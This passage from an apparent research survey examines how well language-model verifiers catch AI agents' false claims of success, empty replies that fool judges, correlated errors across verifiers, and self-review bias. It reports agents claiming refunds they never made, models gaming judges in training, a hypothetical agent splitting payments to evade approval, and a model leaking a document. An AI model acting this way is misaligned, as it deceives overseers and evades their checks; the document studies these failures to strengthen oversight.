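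Among these four models, the false-acceptance rate on ordinary runs was a better guide than F1 to how easily a verifier could be misled, since the verifiers with the highest rates were also the easiest to mislead. Four models are too few to establish a rule, and even o4-mini's false acceptances more than doubled, though the rise was small in absolute terms, so a company that wants to know how a verifier handles misleading reasoning has to test it on examples of such reasoning.

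### Confident endings that nobody crafted

Agents often report success when they have failed, even when nobody has asked them to persuade a verifier. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from a benchmark that checks the final state of a database. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations, and in 616 of those, the agent's closing message claimed a completed action, such as a refund, that did not appear in the database.

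Advani asked five language models to distinguish such false successes from real ones, using several different prompts, and measured their performance by AUROC, the probability that a verifier gives a randomly chosen false success a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best result across all models and prompts was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could not see the closing message. When given the benchmark's full specification of the task, which the agents never had, it scored 0.63. The verifiers had enough information to do better but mostly failed to use it.

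A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. If staff could review only a tenth of the conversations, the classifier's selection would include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best language model's. But the classifier had learned the vocabulary of particular businesses, and its score fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Rewriting the closing messages in a confident style also changed its verdict in about a fifth to a quarter of cases. The classifier would be useful as a first filter for ordinary failures, but it would be a weak defence against crafted traces.

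Advani also reports an AUROC of only 0.54 on a second benchmark, where the verifiers saw just the sequence of tool calls. This low score doesn't necessarily mean that the verifiers judged badly, because the test compared false successes with failures that the agent had admitted. A perfect judge of whether the task was complete would have rejected both and could also have scored about 0.5.

In the first benchmark, false success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 48% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could independently check whether the agent's actions had worked. Advani doesn't claim that the checking caused the difference, since telecom was the only setting of this kind and may differ in other ways. Most benchmarks give agents no reason to be candid. As *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out, an agent that fails but claims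 success gets the same score as one that admits failure.

### Replies with no content

A verifier can also accept text that makes no claim at all. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this when a training run collapsed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their verifier was a language model that compared another model's answers with reference answers and rewarded those that matched. The model in training began to produce replies of fewer than 30 tokens that only announced a solution, and the verifier kept rewarding them. The step scorers described earlier rewarded much the same behaviour, but this verifier had been given the correct answer.

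The researchers then tested ten empty replies on five sets of questions, mostly mathematics. Some replies were a blank or a single punctuation mark, and others were stock phrases used to introduce a solution. A verifier should always reject them. The table gives the average false-acceptance rate and the highest rate for any one reply on any one set.

| Verifier | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
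| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a verifier | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with added empty replies | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The last two rows show how far training can correct the problem. Other researchers had already trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 160,000 graded answers, which removed most of its false acceptances. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples, each just the first sentence of a solution and labeled "no", and retrained the model from scratch. None of the added examples matched the ten test replies. The retrained verifier agreed with human graders almost as well as the earlier version, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of 0.90 compared with 0.91, so it had not just become stricter overall.

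This is an impressive fix for a known fault. However, the added examples were similar to the test replies, so the result is only weak evidence about replies that make false claims.

Larger models were not consistently safer. Within the Qwen family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters best balanced accuracy and resistance. Asking the verifier to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts reduced the 72-billion-parameter model's average false-acceptance rate from 67% to 51%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 13% to 40%.

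Removing the question from the prompt worked much better for mathematics than for open-ended questions. When the larger model was given only the reply and the reference answer, its rate fell from 88% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62% to 50% on open-ended questions. A verifier often needs the question to judge an open-ended answer. Sanayei and colleagues' system for checking agents' runs also narrows what the verifier reads, by giving it one claim and the passage cited for it.

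### Defences and what they cost

The warning in the first table helped every model listed, but GPT-4o's false-acceptance rate still rose by 18 points even with the warning. *Gaming the Judge* also tested a rubric, which makes the verifier list the task's key requirements and check each one. The rubric helped some models, but less consistently than the warning did. With either defence, the false-acceptance rates of several verifiers still rose by more than ten points.

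More computation modestly reduced the effect of false progress claims. Taking the majority of 32 verdicts from GPT-4o instead of 4 lowered it from nearly 93% to about 84%. These must be relative increases, because a rate that starts at 29% cannot rise by 93 points. In absolute terms, the increase would have fallen from roughly 27 points to 25. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for up to 8,000 tokens instead of 1,000 cut the corresponding figure from about 36% to 22%.

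The strongest warnings, or removing the reasoning altogether, produced a relative reduction in the flip rate of up to 30 to 40%. But they also lowered recall, the share of successful runs that the verifier accepts, by 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers conclude that these defences mostly made verifiers stricter and did little to help them tell real progress from false.

For payments, that loss of recall could be far too large. Suppose again that ten payments in ten thousand are fraudulent, and that recall falls as much as it did here. A ten-point drop would mean stopping about a thousand more honest payments to catch at most ten frauds.

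Removing the trace from the prompt prevents it from misleading a verifier, but also takes away honest reasoning that helps the verifier interpret the actions. When the researchers removed unaltered reasoning from the runs, o4-mini's recall fell by about 13 points, and precision, the share of accepted runs that had succeeded, did not improve much for the models they tested.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 works selected from 863. It concludes that good benchmark results do not guarantee a verifier's integrity and that no single defence is enough. In one of the reviewed studies, attempts at manipulation succeeded 32 to 67% of the time against individual defences and 10 to 19% of the time against a committee of seven different models. Such a committee is better than repeated votes from one model, provided its members don't all make the same mistakes.

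Another approach, used in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is to divide the work among parts of the verifier and limit what each part may use as evidence.

1. One model call lists what the task requires. It sees the task and some data about the starting state, but not the agent's reasoning, actions or answer, so the agent cannot redefine the goal.
2. Another call breaks the agent's account into separate claims. A program ties each claim about an action to a recorded tool call and compares their hashes.
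3. Claims about the outcome need a check of the outcome itself, such as running the delivered program. An entry in the action record cannot settle them.
4. A program combines the results by fixed rules. A check that crashes, or that the system cannot carry out, never counts in the agent's favour.

In the fourth version of the payment, the reported phone call would fail at the second step because no tool call matches it. Even if the log contained a call, the system could not fully verify the payment without the evidence required by the third step, which must come from outside the log and show that the account belonged to the supplier.

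Sun and colleagues tested the system on command-line tasks by having it choose the best of five attempts. On the 36 tasks with both good and bad attempts, it chose a good one 30 times. A verifier that used the same underlying model but read only the transcript did so 24 times. The scoring favored the new system, because a tie for first place counted as a success if any tied attempt was good, and a system with only a few grades of verdict is likely to produce ties. The attempts were also ordinary, so the comparison doesn't measure resistance to crafted traces. The system still relies on language models to interpret the task and choose the checks, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a missed requirement can lead to a wrong verdict.

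### False claims and misleading purposes

All these checks work best on claims that the record can contradict, such as which date the agent clicked or whether it made a phone call it reported, because the verifier then has the evidence to catch a false claim.

A misleading account of purpose is harder to catch because it may not contradict anything in the log. Suppose an agent splits a large payment into ten, each just below the approval limit, and writes in its trace that smaller payments will make the supplier's bookkeeping easier. The ten payments are in the log, the amounts are right, and smaller payments may suit the supplier. If the agent's actual purpose was to avoid approval, the log does not record it. Warning the verifier to compare the trace with the actions would not help, because the two agree.

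*A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, 2026) found that a monitor's average accuracy can hide poor performance on a minority of cases, about 23% of those studied, in which the reasoning is the only clue. A company should therefore ask for a verifier's detection rate on these cases separately. If they make up one in ten bad payments, a verifier that misses all of them but catches 95% of the rest still has an average detection rate of about 86%.

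Where possible, a rule should refer to effects that the company can measure. A limit on the total an agent may pay one supplier in a week would catch the ten payments whatever reason the agent gave. But some rules have to refer to the agent's purpose. For example, a rule may allow an agent to delete a file to save space but not to hide a mistake, and the deletion looks the same in the log either way.

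### People reading persuasive explanations

Passing difficult cases to a person helps only if the person is harder to mislead than the model. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 people answers from an AI system with fluent explanations and asked them to rate their trust from 1 to 7. Each person saw 10 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. In about 65% of cases, people said they based their rating mainly on the explanation. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. When people relied on their own knowledge, they trusted correct answers more, with an average of 5.76 compared with 4.47 for wrong ones.

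People also miss some kinds of error much more often than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked 800 people whether a model's reasoning about a moral situation contained an error. They reported an error in 69% of cases where the reasoning contradicted itself and 66% where it included an invented detail, but only 39% where it left out a necessary step. They also reported an error in about 16% of sound explanations. A confident tone made them less likely to notice errors. Models given the same task were also worst at noticing omissions. If this carries over to payments, a clerk and a language model might both overlook a missing confirmation, and having one review the other's work would add less protection than it appears to.

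Reading a trace can still be useful. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people difficult science and mathematics problems with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Compared with seeing the answer alone, seeing the trace raised acceptance of right answers from 60% to 75% and left acceptance of wrong ones at 54%. These results are milder than the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. When people saw an explanation written afterwards to defend the answer, they accepted 58% of wrong answers.

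People accepted wrong answers least often, 47% of the time, when they saw arguments both for and against the answer. An accounts department could try this by having a model argue against each unusual payment alongside the agent's argument for it. The evidence is still slight, because each group had only 25 people who judged four wrong answers each, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

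## Whether a language-model verifier shares the weaknesses of what it checks

If a clerk and a language model can both overlook a missing confirmation, two language models seem even more likely to do so. The same worry applies wherever one model checks another, because the verifier may share the weaknesses of the model it checks.

1. The verifier and the agent learned from similar data by similar methods.
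2. Models with similar training make similar mistakes.
3. When the agent makes a mistake that the verifier shares, the verifier accepts it.
4. So the verifier catches few of the agent's mistakes.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises, because two models can share some mistakes and differ on many others. Whether the conclusion holds depends on how many mistakes they share, which the premises don't specify. The argument also treats three weaknesses as one, though they need different remedies.

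| Weakness | In the invoice example | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared ignorance | Both models wrongly assume that the bank compares the account holder's name with the supplier's | A verifier with different knowledge |
| Leniency towards one's own work | The model that made the payment reviews it too favourably | A different model, or a fresh session |
| The same misleading input | Both models read the thief's telephone number in the supplier record | Information from outside that record |

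### Similar training and similar mistakes

Leading AI companies publish little about their training data, so the evidence that their models learned from similar material is mostly indirect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping text from the public internet, similar training on human feedback and a common architecture as possible causes. But the correlations probably overstate how similar the models are. The paper defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, so when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

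Multiple-choice questions give a cleaner test, because two models that are both wrong can still pick different wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this excess could arise without shared training, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

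A common origin accounted for only part of the agreement. On the larger leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher when both models came from the same company and 7.6 points higher when they had the same base architecture. Even after Kim and colleagues controlled for both factors, more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. A company therefore can't assume that its agent and verifier will make different mistakes just because they come from different developers.

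Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would show:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the average probability that the two models choose the same option, calculated from the probability each gives to every option. If p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities they give to the right option, and each question has n options, then:

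c_exp = p̄₁·p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (n − 1)

CAPA is zero when two models agree no more often than independent ones would, and its maximum is 1. For example, two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is 0.42. Unlike a plain correlation of errors, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

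Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. On both benchmarks they used, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. The researchers could not establish its cause, and they tested the models only on multiple-choice questions. Those models are now old, and the trend may have continued or stopped since.

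Some pairs of models are much less alike than others. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared ten models on 62 questions. The deviations of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12, while the correlations within another group of models averaged 0.84 even after an adjustment for difficulty. The exact figures are uncertain with so few questions, but the gap is wide enough that an average over all models is a poor guide to any particular pair.

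### When a judge shares the mistake

Kim and colleagues also tested how shared mistakes affect judging, by using one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Such a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it gave the same answer, and a right answer as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. The judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

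That set-up treats the judge's own first answer as final, whereas a real verifier reads the other model's work and may revise its answer. Goel and colleagues came closer to real verification. They had nine judge models decide, without an answer key, whether free-text answers from 39 models were right. The questions came from a pool of 8,707. The researchers measured similarity separately, on multiple-choice versions of the questions. The more similar a model was to its judge, the higher its score, with an average correlation of 0.84. After they controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge passed 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model but only 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model.

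Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. Shared ignorance could produce the same result, because a judge without an answer key has little but the answer it would have given to compare against, and a similar model tends to give the same wrong answers. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, so it isn't clear whether a less partial judge would have done better.

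### How often two verifiers accept the same bad case

A company might add a second verifier and release a payment only if both accept it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for what this achieves. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two false-acceptance rates, and ρ the correlation between the verifiers' errors on bad cases. The share of bad cases that both accept is:

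FA = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would give, and the second is the overlap added by correlation. If the verifiers falsely accept 10% and 20% of bad cases, the square root is 0.12. With a correlation of 0.25, FA is 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.12, or 5%. Out of 1,000 bad payments, the two verifiers together would pass 50, while the better one alone would pass 100.

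| Correlation | Both accept | Of those 100, the second verifier stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 80 |
| 0.25 | 5% | 50 |
| 0.67 | 10% | 0 |

The ceiling is 10% because the two verifiers can't both accept a case more often than the stricter one does. The second verifier is useless only at that ceiling. At a correlation of 0.25 it still halves the losses, so the conclusion that a check adds little is too strong. But a company that multiplied the two rates would expect 20 bad payments to get through, when 50 actually would. A second verifier can also add false alarms. If each verifier wrongly rejects 2% of honest payments, the pair will reject between 2% and 4% of them.

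The formula also shows how making verifiers more accurate compares with making them more independent. If the correlation stays at 0.25, cutting the weaker verifier's acceptance rate from 20% to 10% lowers joint acceptance from 5% to 3.25%. Cutting the correlation to 0.15 instead lowers it to 3.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether a model's activations give more independent verdicts than its output. They asked 15 open-weight models from five families whether fixed claims were true, and took two verdicts from each model on each claim. One was the model's own preference for "yes" or "no", and the other came from a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the activations whether a claim is true.

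When both methods were set to accept the same share of claims, two models asked for verdicts both accepted 13.3% of false claims, while two probes of one type, which read the models' activations, both accepted 9.1%. Almost all the improvement came from accuracy. The overlap expected from independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4% of false claims, while the overlap due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes' errors were no more independent, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.25 for the models' verdicts. The comparison also favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled claims, while the models had to answer without that training and without reasoning first.

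Pairing probes from different model families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, joint acceptance rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs and datasets, so choosing the right pair mattered far more than choosing different families.

A company rarely knows which of its past approvals were wrong, so it can't easily count the errors two verifiers share. Gorbett and colleagues show how to get a lower bound on that number. They give both verifiers a claim and its opposite, such as "the supplier confirmed the account" and "the supplier did not confirm the account". Exactly one is true, so if both verifiers accept both claims, they share at least one error.

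On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Without labels, the method could certify that at least 2% to 11% were false. It misses cases where both verifiers accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those verdicts are consistent. If a verifier were trained to be consistent, the method would miss more of its errors.

### Panels and votes

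With three or more verifiers, knowing how often each pair accepts the same bad payments is not enough to work out how often all of them do. For example, three verifiers might each accept 20% of bad payments, with each pair jointly accepting 10%. All three could be accepting the same 10%, or there could be no bad payment that all three accept. A rule requiring unanimous approval would let through 10% of bad payments in the first case and none in the second.

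Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations don't determine how often all models fail together. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 17 (5.2%), whereas a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The size of this gap is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems. When every model fails, neither voting nor routing each question to the best model can give the right answer. For a panel of verifiers that must all approve, the equivalent figure is the share of bad cases that every member accepts.

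One way to express the value of a panel is to convert it into an equivalent number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the formula is:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation was 0.391, making the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, the formula limits the total to about 2.6, however many judges are added. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% predicted for independent judges. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong about 9% of the time. More complex ways of combining the votes closed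 at most 11% of the gap to the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

These results may be worse than a company would see on questions with definite answers. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as correct and deliberately included many items they disagreed on. If people split 55 to 45 and all nine models give the minority answer, the method counts nine shared errors. However, the judges were worth about the same number of votes on a separate task, choosing the better of two responses.

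A panel can be useful even with few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. Together they were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so adding a new family improved the panel more than adding another prompt. Voting can't correct an error that every member makes, and *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging their scores doesn't remove it either.

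### TRUST and its assumptions about auditors

In *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) propose a panel designed to audit reasoning traces. A language model divides the trace into segments, ranging from the overall goal to single operations, and assigns each segment to programs, language models or people. Auditors see only their own segments and commit to their votes before anyone reveals theirs. A segment passes if enough of its auditors approve it, and the whole trace passes if the weighted total of approved segments is high enough. A public ledger records the votes, and human auditors earn money for correct votes and risk losing it for wrong ones.

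The researchers present the design as safe with up to 30% malicious participants. Their proof assumes that auditors err independently, that programs never err, and that only human auditors are malicious. In their main example, a language model errs 5% of the time and an honest person 30%.

The low error rate expected from a majority vote depends largely on the assumption that the models err independently. If five language models vote and three must be right, independent errors of 5% produce a wrong majority in about 0.12% of cases. If the models always err together, the figure is 5%. In an intermediate case, all five share a single verdict 36% of the time and err independently otherwise. The correlation is then 0.36, the average in *SynthAVE*, and the majority is wrong in about 1.9% of cases, some 16 times as often as if all errors were independent.

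In a test on 200 annotated traces, TRUST was 72.4% accurate, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote of language models and 67.7% for the best single model. Huang and colleagues then simulated corrupt auditors by flipping some of the votes. With 20% flipped, accuracy fell to 63.4% for TRUST and 61.4% for the majority vote. Flipping votes is a reasonable way to simulate a few dishonest auditors but a poor way to simulate a crafted trace, which could push all the language-model auditors towards the same wrong verdict.

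TRUST had a more impressive result in a small trial with 15 doctoral students and ten school mathematics problems. Its F1 score was 0.89, compared with 0.77 for people alone and no more than 0.50 for any single model. But variants that cut the traces at random or at fixed intervals scored only 0.40, so the mix of auditors alone can't explain the result.

Huang and colleagues also point out that 70% to 85% of reasoning segments are typically correct, so an auditor who approves everything can appear competent. They suggest planting segments with known errors to expose such auditors. A company could use these segments to measure how often its verifiers miss the same errors as one another.

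They also tested whether models favour their own reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B approved its own traces 44 percentage points more often than those of DeepSeek-R1-1.5B. The DeepSeek model also approved the GPT-OSS traces more often than its own, by 11 points, perhaps because they were better. The researchers interpret these results as favouritism in GPT-OSS and excessive self-criticism in DeepSeek, but a fair test of leniency has to keep the work the same and change only its apparent author.

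### Models reviewing their own actions

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, ran that kind of test on ten models. In the baseline, a user presented an action in a new conversation and asked the model to rate it. In the other conditions, the action appeared in the model's own earlier reply, or the model produced the action and rating in one reply. The researchers compared ratings of identical actions, so differences in quality could not explain the results.

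In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote fixes for software problems and rated their correctness, while automated tests established which fixes worked. In a new conversation, its ratings separated working from broken fixes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the fix was in an earlier reply and to 0.89 when GPT-5 rated it in the same reply, mainly because GPT-5 rated broken fixes higher. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in every format, so the format alone did little harm in this experiment unless the model was judging its own work.

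The effect on decisions could be large. In one setting, planted instructions had led models to write insecure code, and a model was five times as likely to approve the code when it was presented as the model's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after it had leaked the document itself.

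Telling a model that it had written the code typically changed its rating by less than half a point on a ten-point scale. Giving it more room to reason didn't consistently help. Moving the action into a new conversation largely avoids the problem, so a company should not ask its payment agent to approve a transfer in the same session in which the agent prepared it.

Developers can easily miss this bias because they often test monitors on stored examples produced by another model or a person. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the bias may be larger or smaller in long runs. If a model lacks the knowledge to catch an error in its own work, checking that work in a new conversation does not help.

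### Which differences help

Checking is sometimes easier than doing, which weakens the inheritance argument even when the verifier and agent are the same model. Someone who can't solve a Sudoku can still check a completed one. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) reports that models typically performed better as verifiers than as solvers. In those experiments, however, the verifier had several chances to find a right answer because it chose among several, whereas an auditor usually has to accept or reject a single payment.

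**A different model family.** In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks. They measured the verifier's gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. For example, a solver might be right 60% of the time, with a verifier that accepts 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Then 87% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 27 points. If the verifier accepts 60% of wrong answers because it shares the solver's mistakes, the gain falls to 9 points.

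The gain from verification was largest when the solver and verifier came from different families and smallest when a model checked itself. It also shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. More capable models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Self-checking may have helped less partly because the Qwen3 models already checked themselves in 96% of their answers, which left less for a second check to find. Mathematical and logical tasks benefited most, but a payment depends more on facts than on mathematics or logic.

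These findings look more favourable to mixing model families than those of Gorbett and colleagues, who found a benefit of at most about one percentage point. But Lu and colleagues had verifiers judge answers that other models had written, while Gorbett and colleagues had two models judge claims that neither had written. Gorbett and colleagues acknowledge that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output. A verifier from another family may therefore help more when it checks an agent's work than when it gives a second opinion alongside an existing verifier.

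**A measured difference in how models write.** Instead of relying on family names, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts. They compressed pairs of responses with ordinary file-compression software. If C(x) is the compressed length of response x, and xy is the two responses joined together, the distance between them is:

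NCD = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

Two responses that share much structure compress well together, which gives them a low distance. After removing the effects of length and character frequencies, Tieman and Markou found that more distant models shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, though the association was modest. Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen for their distance gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. They gave only slightly more right answers, so much of the improvement came from votes that reached no majority. If the vote were on a payment, that outcome would mean asking a person. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested the method on agents or reasoning traces.

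A verifier designed differently from the model it checks may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. When one decision model, Jev, was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. Some shared errors may reflect rating conventions that the human raters followed but the judges were not given. The other decision model is a retrained Qwen language model, so it differs from the ordinary judges more in design than in origin.

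**Different information and tools.** Giving verifiers better evidence has improved them more than any of these differences between models. In the tests by Sanayei and colleagues described earlier, a verifier that checked claims against the action record did far better than one that used the same underlying model but saw only the agent's final response. The first verifier also followed a more elaborate procedure, so the record may not account for the whole gap. Zhong and colleagues likewise found that a program that recalculated the steps of a trace outperformed a language model that judged them. But the added information can be incomplete. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, judges tend to accept too many wrong answers when they have no reference answer, but when they rely only on references, they penalise correct answers that the references omit.

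Verifiers especially need outside information when someone has prepared misleading input, because low correlation between their errors on ordinary cases then offers little protection. If a crafted trace raises two verifiers' false-acceptance rates from 10% and 20% to 40% and 50%, the chance that both wrongly accept it rises from 2% to 20%, even if their errors remain independent. A different model that reads the same supplier record might be no better at catching the false telephone number, but the agent's own model would have the evidence to reject the payment if it were given the number from the original signed contract in a new session.

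## What theory says about a weak checker facing a strong arguer

The error rates measured so far describe how verifiers performed on particular collections of traces. They put no limit on how often someone can fool a verifier by looking for the cases it gets wrong and crafting traces to match. Complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, offers a way to state such a limit. Theorists study a powerful but untrusted arguer, called the prover, facing a verifier with far less computing power or knowledge. They look for guarantees that hold whatever the prover does.

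### Soundness, completeness and average accuracy

The two guarantees use two small numbers, γ and δ.

- **Completeness:** for every true claim x, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept x with probability at least 1 − γ.
- **Soundness:** for every false claim x and every prover P\*, the verifier accepts x with probability at most δ.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the strict version, in which both numbers are zero. Each guarantee covers every claim separately, so the probabilities come from chance events during the check, such as the verifier's random choice of questions, and not from the choice of claim.

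Accuracy, by contrast, is an average over the claims and provers in a particular test. If ten payments in ten thousand are fraudulent, a verifier that accepts everything is 99.9% accurate. It is also perfectly complete, because it accepts every legitimate payment, but it has no soundness, because it accepts every fraudulent one too. A verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound but useless, because it never approves a legitimate payment.

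A verifier can have a low false-acceptance rate and still be unsound. Suppose it accepts 50 of 1,000 bad traces and always gives the same verdict on the same trace. Its false-acceptance rate is 5%, but it always accepts those 50, so no δ below 1 satisfies the definition of soundness. A prover that can find one of them will succeed every time. Models in training did something similar when they found the phrasing that step scorers overvalued.

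### Repeated attempts

A prover who can't find a weak spot can still keep trying. If a verifier wrongly accepts 5% of bad traces, the chance that it accepts at least one of 20 independent bad traces is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

An operator who generates 20 traces for a bad payment and needs only one to pass would therefore succeed about 64% of the time. To keep that chance at 5%, the verifier would have to accept no more than about 0.26% of bad traces. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which real attempts rarely are. Twenty near-identical traces may all fail for the same reason, which helps the verifier, but an operator who learns from each rejection can do much better than the formula predicts.

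A soundness guarantee also weakens with repetition. If each review has a soundness error of at most δ, the chance that at least one of 20 reviews accepts a false claim is at most 20δ. A company can use this bound only if it counts every attempt, including those the operator would prefer to discard.

A verifier benefits from repetition when it runs many fresh checks on one claim and rejects the claim if any check fails. If a false claim has an independent 50% chance of passing each check, it has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 checks.

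### Why questioning helps

Interactive proofs rely on this kind of repetition. In a standard illustration, a prover tells a colour-blind verifier that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether it swapped them. If the colours differ, the prover can always answer correctly. If they don't, the prover can only guess, and has about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the verifier can be almost certain that the colours differ.

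The method works because the verifier chooses its question at random after the prover has made the claim, and can test the answer itself. A verifier with only a finished trace can do neither, because the trace covers only the questions its author chose to raise. A language model that questions an agent and then judges whether the replies sound plausible still has no test of whether they are correct.

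Suppose an agent claims that suppliers confirmed all 100 of last month's payments by telephone. An auditor picks payments at random and looks for each call in the phone company's records. If 20 payments were unconfirmed, 13 draws give the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one was unconfirmed, the auditor needs 95 draws for the same chance. Random checks are therefore much better at exposing claims that are wrong in many places than claims that are wrong in only one.

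Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, extend this reasoning to human checkers who make mistakes. Let q be the largest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c the smallest chance that the person performs the check correctly. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most:

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed to bring the product of these bounds down to δ. If a list of 100 requirements has one violation, q is 0.99. If the person performs 90% of checks correctly, q̄ is 0.991, and reaching a δ of 5% takes 332 checks. That is more than three times the length of the list, because the draws can repeat and the person can err.

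More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail by accident. Zhang and colleagues work through an example in which someone verifies a matrix multiplication, aiming to accept a false claim at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time. One large check gives bounds of 6.2% and 94%, so it misses the first target. Five small checks give 3.3% and 91%, which meets both. These bounds rest on assumed figures for human reliability that nobody has yet tested. Measuring people's average success rate would not be enough, because the bound on human error has to hold against every prover, including one who answers accurately but arranges the answers so that they are hard to check.

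### Learning a check by playing a game

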